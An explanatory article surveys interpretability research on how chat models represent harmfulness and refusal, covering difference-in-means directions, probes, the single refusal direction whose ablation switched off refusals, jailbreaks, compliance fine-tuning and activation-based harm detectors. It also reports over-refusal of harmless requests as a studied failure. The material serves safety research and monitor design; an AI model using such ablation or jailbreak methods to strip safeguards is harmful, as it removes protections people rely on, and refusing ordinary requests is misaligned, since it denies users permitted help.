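# How Language Models Internally Represent Different Kinds of Harm

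## Harmfulness, refusal and directions in a language model

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for hate speech or help with weapons. The model converts each request into long lists of numbers, called activations. A fairly simple calculation on these activations can usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before the model starts its reply. It is harder to know what the calculation detects. If a model refuses both to explain how to make a bomb and to write a racist pamphlet, it may have computed the same signal in both cases, something like "harmful", or it may equally have computed a different signal for each request, with both leading to refusal.

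If a model represents all harm with one signal, a monitor built from requests about weapons should also catch hate speech, and an attack that suppresses the signal should make the model vulnerable to every kind of misuse at once. If it uses several signals, each kind of harm needs its own examples and tests. Most experiments on whether there is one signal or several compare directions in activation space.

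### Finding a direction and using it

Chat models are transformers, networks that pass a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the network carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

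The information in this vector depends on the token at which a researcher reads it. A token's vector can hold information about the text before it but not after it, so the last token of a request is the first place where the whole request can be represented. A few fixed template tokens follow, marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. They add no content, but the model keeps computing there, and its activations at these tokens may carry different information from its activations at the end of the request.

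The usual recipe for a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, choose a layer and a token position, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A linear encoding of harmfulness would explain why something this crude works. Suppose some set of weights w gives harmful requests a higher average score w·x than harmless ones. Then w·r is positive for any such w, so adding r to an activation must raise its score. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no other direction carries this guarantee. The guarantee depends on linearity, and it holds for anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including things the researcher never meant to vary.

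Researchers can also look for the same kind of property by training a probe, which scores an activation x as w·x + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples. They often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful requests score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

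A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) warns that a probe can rely on the vocabulary or format of its dataset. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" when a probe weights it heavily but changing the activations along it hardly changes the network's output.

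Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even a cosine of 0.3 means some overlap. However, residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, and these can dominate the result. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 for a single model pair, depending on the split of the data, and uses cosines computed on rescaled activations instead.

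To find out whether a direction does anything, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds the direction, usually multiplied by some strength α:

x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, where r̂ is r scaled to length one:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

### The refusal direction of 2024

Most later work on the subject builds on an experiment that used these tools. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions, pooled from four benchmarks, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed a difference in means for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one vector per model that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind.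 Ablating the vector had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

Ablating that one vector at all layers and positions made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have declined, and adding it made them decline harmless ones. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with the vector added replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it was unable to help. Arditi and colleagues then built the ablation into the weights and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of them, up from 9.5% before the edit. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. The edit barely changed scores on most general-ability tests.

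One direction was enough to switch refusal off and on, but it was unclear what that direction represented. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the subtraction could not separate "this is harmful" from "decline this". Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a functional name and allowed that the vector might represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple meaning. They also cited two earlier groups who had argued that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently.

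Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that researchers often assumed the refusal direction represents harmfulness and used it to predict whether a prompt is harmful. They found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different token positions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) still builds its vectors from the same difference of means and calls them harmfulness directions, but it distinguishes between scoring prompts along the vector to see whether harm is decodable and adding or removing the vector to see whether refusal changes.

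The 2024 experiment provides little evidence about kinds of harm because it pooled its harmful examples and averaged over them. The average is a single vector however similar the examples are.

### Where harm categories come from

The categories of harm come from companies' rules and from dataset makers' instructions to annotators, not from discoveries inside a model. Five recur in the experiments: weapons, cyber (malware and intrusion into computer systems), sexual content, self-harm and hate. All five appear in some form in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, but their boundaries differ between the two policies and differ again in the research datasets.

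Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails*, one of the larger datasets, by having crowdworkers check question-answer pairs against 14 harm categories. Their larger release contains 333,963 annotated pairs. Another dataset, CatQA, sorts harm into 11 categories with five subcategories each. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses CatQA's categories.

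| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | BeaverTails | CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Own entry | Own heading | Shared with drugs and banned substances | Split between illegal activity and physical harm |
| Cyber | Shared with damage to property and intellectual-property infringement | Own heading | None | Malware, with cybercrime under illegal activity |
| Sexual | Sexual violence and non-consensual content | All sexually explicit content | Explicit and adult content | Adult content, including adult humour |
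| Self-harm | With suicide and disordered eating | Under psychologically harmful conduct | Own category | Under physical harm |
| Hate | Hate-based violence, under terrorism and violence | With incitement to violence | With offensive language | With harassment and violence |

A "weapons direction" from BeaverTails would therefore be partly a drugs direction. Labels also overlap within the dataset, because a question-answer pair can carry several. Ji and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.408 between the labels for discrimination and hate speech. Two categories that share prompts will have similar directions for that reason alone. The annotators also judged each question together with its answer, so a label may not describe the question, which is the only part of the pair a model has when it answers or refuses.

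### Different directions with a shared component

Suppose activations had only three dimensions, with a weapons direction of (1, 1, 0) and a hate direction of (1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2 and they are 60 degrees apart. Their average is (1, ½, ½), and the cosine of either one with that average is about 0.87. Researchers who compare the two directions with each other will therefore report that the model represents the categories differently, while those who compare each with a pooled "harm" direction will report a strong common signal, and both reports will be correct.

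The example also shows what happens when someone takes the common part away. Park and colleagues compute a general harm vector g from prompts of all categories and subtract from each category vector v the part that lies along it:

residual = v − (v·ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length one. With the average above as g, weapons keeps (0, ½, −½) and hate keeps (0, −½, ½). These are exact opposites because subtracting the average of two vectors from each one always leaves remainders that cancel, whatever the two categories are. With 11 categories and a general vector that comes from a separate pool of prompts, as in Park and colleagues' study, the effect is much weaker, but it still pushes the residuals apart.

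### What a common baseline does

The shared component in the example, the first coordinate, may come from the harmless baseline rather than from harmfulness. Each difference in means subtracts the mean of a harmless set, and many studies use the same harmless set for every category. For instance, the average weapons prompt could be at (0, 1, 0) and the average hate prompt at (0, 0, 1), which share no component and have a cosine of 0. If the harmless baseline is at (−1, 0, 0), subtracting it gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the same two directions as in the example, with a cosine of 0.5.

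The three averages are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the category directions are the two sides that meet at the baseline. Any three sets of prompts whose averages are equally far apart give the same 60-degree angle, and so the same cosine of 0.5, even if the sets are recipes, poems and tax questions. A cosine of 0.5 against a common baseline is therefore weak evidence for a general harm signal. The baseline may be far from both harmful sets because it is harmless, or because its sentences are shorter, more polite or punctuated differently.

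In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions used to estimate a direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Researchers usually measure harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, so this accidental difference in endings affects the estimated direction.

One remedy is to give each category its own baseline. Park and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly the same wording, so that topic and phrasing largely cancel. For example, they pair a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis with one to grow heirloom tomatoes. The prompts match less closely in some categories. Their sample pair for hate contrasts a post mocking an ethnic group with a post celebrating one, so the two differ in sentiment as well as harm. They also keep only pairs in which the model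 refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, so harm and refusal remain confounded, as in 2024.

Another remedy is to use closely related content as the baseline. To find a direction specific to pain, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, subtracted a pool of sentences that included fear, anger, disgust and harmless bodily sensations, which removed whatever pain shares with them. For harm, the baseline would be other harmful requests, but this can overcorrect. If weapons and hate serve as each other's baseline, their directions are (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), with a cosine of −1, although the same activations gave 0.5 earlier.

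Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested for this problem directly. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, they fitted one direction that separates harmful prompts from neutral ones and another that separates questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is, from the same neutral prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.25. To check that the shared neutral set had not produced this geometry, they trained a classifier to separate harmful from self-referential prompts without using neutral ones. It separated held-out prompts perfectly, with average scores of +81 and −78, and neutral prompts averaged about +3. This is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ, though the fit used only ten prompts per category. It doesn't show where the overlap of 0.25 comes from, because neutral prompts would also score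 near the middle if the three categories were equally far apart, and in that case sharing a neutral set would be enough to make the two directions overlap.

### Four things "separate" can mean

A claim that a model encodes weapons and hate separately may be a geometric claim that the two directions differ by more than chance. Testing it requires knowing how similar separate estimates of the same category's direction are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions within single categories from small samples, with 32 prompts on each side, and the estimates typically had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. A cosine of 0.5 between categories is therefore far too low for sampling noise to explain.

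The claim may be about decodability, meaning that a probe can identify from the activations which kind of harm a prompt contains. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a probe that reads ten categories from the residual stream at the last prompt token, with an average AUROC of 0.937. AUROC was lowest for harassment (0.889) and highest for hate (0.972), while shuffled labels gave 0.497. All the prompts were harmful, so the probe had to distinguish kinds of harm from one another, but it could do so by topic. A model that represents topics will therefore pass such a test even if it has only a single harm signal. In the three-dimensional example, the second coordinate alone distinguishes weapons from hate, regardless of the first coordinate's value.

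The claim may also be causal, meaning that removing the weapons direction changes how the model treats weapons requests and leaves hate requests alone. Cosines between the directions are not enough to establish this. Ablating the weapons direction (1, 1, 0) from a hate activation (1, 0, 1) leaves (½, −½, 1), which halves the coordinate they share. If refusal depends on that coordinate, the model also becomes more likely to write hate speech. Orthogonal directions would avoid this side effect, but later layers can still feed both into one mechanism, so Khindkar and Povarova do not treat an angle as proof of independence under intervention.

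Finally, the claim can be about weights, the parameters that are fixed after training, unlike activations, which change with each prompt. The test is whether the parameters behind one kind of harm can be deleted without affecting another. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that deleting weights identified from one harm category also reduced harmful answers in the others. This result is about how a model writes harmful text and doesn't show how it recognises a harmful request.

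## Harmfulness and refusal read at two token positions

The 2024 experiment could not tell harmfulness apart from refusal. Doing that requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues built their study around such prompts, using chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They posted the study in July 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

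Zhao and colleagues first observed that models refused harmful requests much less often when they left out all the template tokens that follow a request, even though the request itself was unchanged. They took this as a sign that refusal forms at the template tokens, at least in some cases. Another possible explanation is that, without these tokens, the prompt is no longer in the format on which developers train the model to refuse, so the model may continue the text instead of answering it. Still, the observation led them to test what changes between the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, which both have access to the whole request.

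### Prompts that the models get wrong

Zhao and colleagues collected plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, and sorted them into four types by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two of the types are what developers want: refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. The activations of each formed a reference cluster. The other two types are mistakes, and the experiment asks which cluster they join. One way to score this is to take the difference between two cosine similarities:

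s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

Here h is the activation for one prompt. If h has a similarity of 0.6 to the mean of the refused harmful cluster and 0.4 to the mean of the accepted harmless cluster, s is 0.2. A positive s means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful cluster.

The model refused all the harmful reference prompts and accepted all the harmless ones, so those prompts can't show whether the clusters are based on harmfulness or refusal. The model's mistakes can, because in those cases it accepted harmful prompts or refused harmless ones. Whether these prompts clustered by harmfulness or by refusal depended on the token position.

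| Type of prompt | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last token of the instruction, the model's representations of prompts clustered by whether the prompts were harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. By the last token of the template, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

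Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement at neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. For Llama 2, they covered the last three tokens of the instruction and every template token after it. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that harmfulness predicts in all the models. Earlier tokens predictably do worse, because their representations cannot include the end of the request. Template tokens come after the full request, but the pattern still did not hold there in every model. A researcher who measures harmfulness one token too late may therefore get a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

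Zhao and colleagues call the score at the last instruction token the model's "belief" of harmfulness and the score at the last template token its belief of refusal. Each score measures only where a vector lies relative to two groups of other vectors, so "belief" implies more than they measured. The two scores do not always move together. A harmless request that the model refuses can have a high refusal score and a low harmfulness score, and a harmful request that it answers can have the reverse.

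Similar wording could explain part of this clustering. If the accepted harmful prompts came from the same benchmarks as the refused ones, they would share vocabulary and phrasing, which could pull them together at the last instruction token whether or not the model represented harm there. The clusters are correlational evidence and can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

### Two directions that both cause refusal

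They computed the harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the template. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only around 0.1. The similarity partly depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that in Llama 3.1 8B it peaks around layer 12 and falls in the late layers.

Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, as in the 2024 experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction also causes refusals in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Suppose a researcher adds the harmfulness direction to a request for a cake recipe and the model declines. The added vector may have made the request look dangerous, which led the model to refuse. Or the vector may be a second refusal direction, which produces a refusal without changing how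 the model assesses the request. The refusal isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and neither is a low cosine similarity between the two directions, because it doesn't prove that they have separate effects.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a prompt that would make a model say yes when it detects harm. They rewrote each instruction as a statement about what the user wants, then asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical opening for a compliant reply, and "No" is a typical word of refusal. The added question therefore reverses the pattern in ordinary use, where a harmful request leads to refusal words and a harmless one to words of acceptance.

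Without steering, the model answers "No" to the cake request because baking a cake is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", which is the expected result if the direction makes the model treat the request as harmful. If the direction only produced refusal words, the answer would have stayed "No".

Zhao and colleagues also ran the task in the other direction, starting from a harmful request and subtracting the harmfulness direction. Their slides illustrate both cases:

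| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because two experiments together suggest that the vector raises the model's estimate of harm. That would explain why the model both refuses a plain request for a cake recipe and answers "Certainly" to a question about harm. A vector that merely promoted words like "Certainly" would not cause the refusal, and one that merely promoted refusal words would not cause the "Certainly" answer. The question about harm also weakens the explanation from shared wording, since a vector that captured only a benchmark's phrasing would be unlikely to reverse the model's answers to it.

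The answers don't show which concept of harm the model represents. The question is broad, and a direction for "illegal", "dangerous" or "the kind of thing people object to" could produce the same answers.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the task to study attention heads, the smaller units within a model that move information between tokens. They concluded that the safety-related heads they had found mainly serve harm recognition in Llama 2 7B but refusal in Qwen2.5 7B.

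### Could the model be misjudging the requests?

Zhao and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for the clusters at the last template token. That token may also encode harmfulness, which the model sometimes misjudges. The model would then answer some harmful requests because it had classed them as harmless, and their activations would join the harmless cluster. Harmless requests that it had classed as harmful would join the harmful cluster. This would produce the same results at that token.

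The results at the instruction rule out the simplest version of this, in which the model never registers the harm. But the activation there could be a first impression that the model revises, for better or worse, over the next few tokens. It could, for example, be a reaction to alarming words. Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse often contain such words, as in the classic example of asking how to kill a computer process. If the model were reacting to the words, these requests should look harmful at the end of the instruction, but Zhao and colleagues found that their activations there fell on the harmless side.

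The inversion task also suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it to the cake request should have changed the answer to "Certainly", but the model generally kept answering "No". The intervention was strong enough to change an answer, since adding the same direction to the bomb request turned "Certainly" into "No". More perceived harm would have had the opposite effect.

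The task shows that the refusal direction and the harmfulness direction have opposite effects on the answer, so they can't be two estimates of one signal. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harmfulness in place, but the task can't really establish this. If the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, the model might have come to regard the cake as harmful and still answered "No".

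A reader of the LessWrong post about the study pointed out that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question about harm, but the steered model answered it with "No". The reader suggested that this undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal. One of the study's authors replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description and agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow, making the model produce words that mean refusal. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the author expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No". The exchange did not settle whether chat models have any internal concept of declining beyond the words they use for it.

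Two later studies offer conflicting evidence on the misjudgment objection. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts into regions and checked which regions contained only harmful prompts. In the best-separated layer, such regions held 99% of the harmful prompts in Gemma 2 2B and all of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these prompts still got an answer. Harm can therefore be readable from the activations even when refusal fails, which suggests that the failure comes after recognition. However, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from five safety benchmarks, so differences in style may account for some of the near-perfect separation.

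This result also complicates the division between the two tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful prompts the model accepts lie closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the template. Both findings can hold, because a prompt can be closer to the average harmless prompt overall and still differ from all harmless prompts in some smaller respect. The later activations may mostly reflect the refusal signal but still contain the harm signal.

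*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that harmless requests the model refuses overlap with the prompts it answers in a two-dimensional plot of layer 12 activations. Zhao and colleagues instead found them nearer to refused harmful prompts at the template. Layer 12 is where the model's activations best distinguish between tasks, and a plot of this kind shows only the largest sources of variation, so it could miss a refusal signal in another dimension. Still, the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that all refusals look alike at the end of the prompt.

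### Does a different token mean a different concept?

The two directions that Zhao and colleagues compared are supposed to represent different concepts, harm and refusal, but they also come from different tokens. A transformer can store the same information differently at different tokens, because attention heads multiply whatever they copy by a learned matrix, which can rotate it. If the model computed "harmful" at the end of the instruction and copied it to the template in rotated form, the two directions would have a low cosine similarity even though they encoded the same concept. A cosine similarity of 0.1 between directions from different positions is therefore poor evidence that they represent different concepts.

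The prompts that the model handled wrongly are better evidence. If the token at the end of the template held only a rotated copy of the earlier harm signal, accepted harmful prompts would still be grouped with refused ones there, because rotating a signal doesn't change which prompts have it. Instead, they were grouped with accepted harmless prompts. Together with the opposite effects in the inversion task, this makes it unlikely that the signal is just a copy.

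A cleaner test would keep the concept fixed and vary the token position. Chua and colleagues come close by estimating the harm and refusal directions from both the prompt and the model's reply. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, each concept's direction in the prompt is aligned with its direction in the reply, while the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. At that layer, at least, the direction depends more on the concept than on where it is measured.

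One can also look for the two signals in different parts of the network at the same token. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared attention and MLPs in 18 pairs of base models and their chat versions from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the chat models, it measured them where the answer begins. It traced recognition of harm to attention and the writing of the refusal signal to the MLPs. If that is right, the two signals can be distinguished without comparing different tokens.

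The same study looked at six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that can reason at length before answering. Throughout the reasoning, a probe could still decode whether the request was harmful, but the MLPs wrote a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer. The positions where harmfulness and refusal are clearest are a few template tokens apart in Llama 2, but may be pages apart in a model that reasons first. The important boundary seems to be the point where the model must begin its answer, which in older chat models is also the end of the template.

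### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used the two scores to study what happens when a jailbreak works. They tested three techniques. Adversarial suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm optimises and appends to the request. Persuasion wraps the request in an argument for answering it, and prompt templates insert it into prewritten text. For comparison, they used harmful requests that the models refused.

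Jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, so at the end of the template they looked like requests the model was about to answer. Their harmfulness scores varied, but some were still large. In those cases, the model represented the request as harmful at the end of the instruction but answered it anyway.

The conference slides state without qualification that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful, but the abstract limits this claim to "certain jailbreak methods". The abstract's wording on how much of the signal survives also changed, from "without reversing" the belief of harmfulness in the July version to "without suppressing" in the NeurIPS version. The difference matters because a score can drop from 0.2 to 0.02 without reversing. That score would still count as recognition if judged by its sign, but a monitor with any reasonable threshold would not flag the prompt.

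A jailbreak can keep a model from recognizing a request as harmful, or it can block only the refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on requests disguised in various encodings, argues that the two cases call for opposite remedies. A model that no longer represents the request as harmful needs more or better safety data, whereas one that still does but fails to act on it needs a repair to the link between that representation and refusal. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the study tried to tell them apart with a probe, but it withdrew that analysis after finding that the probe did not transfer reliably to encoded text. A probe trained on ordinary requests may fail on disguised ones even when the model still recognizes the harm, and that failure looks like a loss of recognition.

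Jailbreaks don't change the model's weights. Anyone who can train an open model can stop it from refusing more directly, by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance with harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that this had minimal impact on the harmfulness score. The fine-tuned models accepted harmful instructions, but their activations at the end of each instruction still represented it as harmful.

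The study's project page extends this finding to the refusal score, which is harder to reconcile with the other results because fine-tuning had reversed the models' behaviour. If the activations at the template still grouped harmful requests with refused ones, the score there no longer tracked behaviour, and the change must have happened later. The refusal score would then reflect how the original model tended to respond, which a fine-tuned model can override. This wouldn't affect the result for harmfulness.

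### Latent Guard

If a model internally represents a request as harmful even when it answers it, a developer can use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a prompt by which cluster its activation is closer to. The system can then cut off replies to flagged prompts. The detector uses activations the model already computes, so it doesn't require a second model.

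The paper compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The test prompts included successful jailbreaks, harmful instructions that the models accepted, and harmless ones that they refused. In one of its best comparisons, on persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 17.8%. The abstract describes Latent Guard's performance across jailbreak methods as comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3.

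All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so accuracy on them is the share that a detector flags, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Harmless instructions that models wrongly refuse provide a check against such over-flagging, and Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was particularly effective on those too. The 75% accuracy means that roughly three in four successful persuasion prompts were still on the harmful side of Qwen2's activations, so even with one technique and one model, attacks differed in whether they removed the model's recognition of harm.

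The fine-tuning attack hardly changed the harmfulness score, so the detector, unlike refusals, should keep working on a model that someone has trained to comply with harmful requests. The detector helps only where the developer still controls how the model runs, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

Detectors of this type have since improved. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (ICML 2026) introduced HERALD, which stores one direction per layer and tracks how a prompt's harmfulness changes from layer to layer. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the directions take up 262 kilobytes. On OLMo2 7B, HERALD averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms). On adversarial jailbreaks it scored 98.4, against 96.9 for the best guard model, and it beat earlier detectors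 based on hidden activations by 2.3 to 4.1 points. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) presents a detector that also combines several layers. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did and stayed more than 94% accurate under adversarial attack.

These scores support the claim that information about harm is usually present in the activations when a model complies. They are weaker evidence for a single harm signal, because a detector with a direction in every layer could score well by picking up several signals, each for a different kind of harm.

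### Harm categories at the two positions

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model might therefore have several harm signals at the end of the instruction that lead to much the same refusal signal at the end of the template. If so, monitors would need examples of each category, but a single attack on the refusal signal would still work across all of them.

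Other work also supports the consistency of refusal, within limits. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that the directions for refusing harmful requests are nearly the same across tasks, and ablating one shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions across eleven categories, but the categories range from safety to incomplete requests and over-refusal, so they differ in the reason for declining and not only in the kind of harm.

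The contrast between the two positions could also come from the topics of the requests and the way refusals begin. At the end of an instruction, the model has just processed text about a particular subject, so directions for weapons and hate speech would differ there by topic alone. At the end of the template, the model is about to produce the first word of its reply, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words whatever the request, so directions measured there would be similar. The category result therefore fits equally well whether the model has many harm signals or a single harm signal alongside representations of many topics.

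Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference could help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to accept unsafe content in one area starts to behave unsafely in others. Fine-tuning may mainly change the refusal signal, which the areas share, rather than the more specific harm signals. Training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request would then weaken its refusal of all the others. They left testing this hypothesis to future work.

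## Fifty-five harm types probed in Llama 3.1

In July 2025, Shah and colleagues reported training probes for 55 types of harm, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. They called their framework multidimensional, but the 55 directions they found were nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues, whose study appeared the same month, suspected that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories. If they do, dividing harm more finely should reveal more distinct directions.

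### One probe for each type of harm

The 55 types are the subcategories of CatQA, the dataset that Park and colleagues also used. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) took the dataset's main categories from OpenAI's and Meta's policies. They collected ten harmful questions for each subcategory, with help from a language model that had no safety training. The subcategories include tax planning and debt management, with questions about exploiting tax loopholes or manipulating a credit report. A chat model might not represent these as harmful.

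For each of the 55 subcategories, Shah and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish the ten harmful questions from ten harmless Alpaca prompts, for a total of 1,760 probes. They trained the main set on what attention adds to the residual stream at each layer, and a second set on the residual stream itself.

The main probes averaged an accuracy of 0.90 on test data and an AUROC of about 0.97. Accuracy hardly varied between subcategories, so a probe for tax planning did about as well as one for weapons. On other datasets, accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Shah and colleagues repeated the work on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model and got an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.98. The Qwen2 probes usually classified school maths problems as harmless, but their accuracy on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, varied widely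 between layers.

### How many directions are there?

Each probe has a weight vector, which can serve as the direction for its type of harm. To count how many distinct directions the 55 vectors amount to, Shah and colleagues used effective rank. Stack the vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₅₅. Each squared singular value measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes, with the most important axis first. The effective rank at a threshold τ is the number of axes needed to reach that share of the total:

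r(τ) = smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

In Llama 3.1, a single axis was enough to reach 95% in every layer but one. It would take 53 axes if the 55 directions were all at right angles and equally long.

A simple model shows how similar the directions must be for this to happen. Suppose n vectors of length one all have the same cosine similarity c with each other. The table of their cosines has 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else, and its largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)c. The eigenvalues add up to n, so the first axis has a share of

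(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If all pairs of the n = 55 directions had the same cosine c, a 95% share for the first axis would require c to be about 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees between any two directions. If c were 0.5, the share would be only 51%. The actual cosines vary from pair to pair, but for vectors of length one the share always equals the average squared cosine between the vectors and the first axis. A share of 95% therefore puts a typical direction about 13 degrees from that axis, which Shah and colleagues call the dominant direction.

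Llama's directions for racial hate and employment scams are about as similar to each other as repeated estimates of a single category's refusal direction are in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, although the models and methods differ.

The probes all share the same harmless set, but that alone can't explain this, since the cosines would be only 0.5 if all the sets of prompts were equally far apart. For differences in means, a cosine of 0.95 requires the harmful sets to be only about a third as far from each other as they are from the harmless set. Something makes all 55 types of question resemble one another and differ from Alpaca, whether that is harm or another feature they share.

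Shah and colleagues also checked whether the small remaining differences follow CatQA's 11 categories. They clustered the directions by similarity and compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072, so directions for two types in the same category, such as trojans and ransomware, were about as likely to share a cluster as chance would predict. With ten questions per type, much of the difference between probes may be sampling noise, so this isn't strong evidence that the model lacks such groupings.

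### Why a second probe still works

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes did almost as well as the originals, which seems to contradict the idea of a single direction.

| Model | Accuracy, first probe | Accuracy, second probe | AUROC, first probe | AUROC, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
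| Qwen2 7B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

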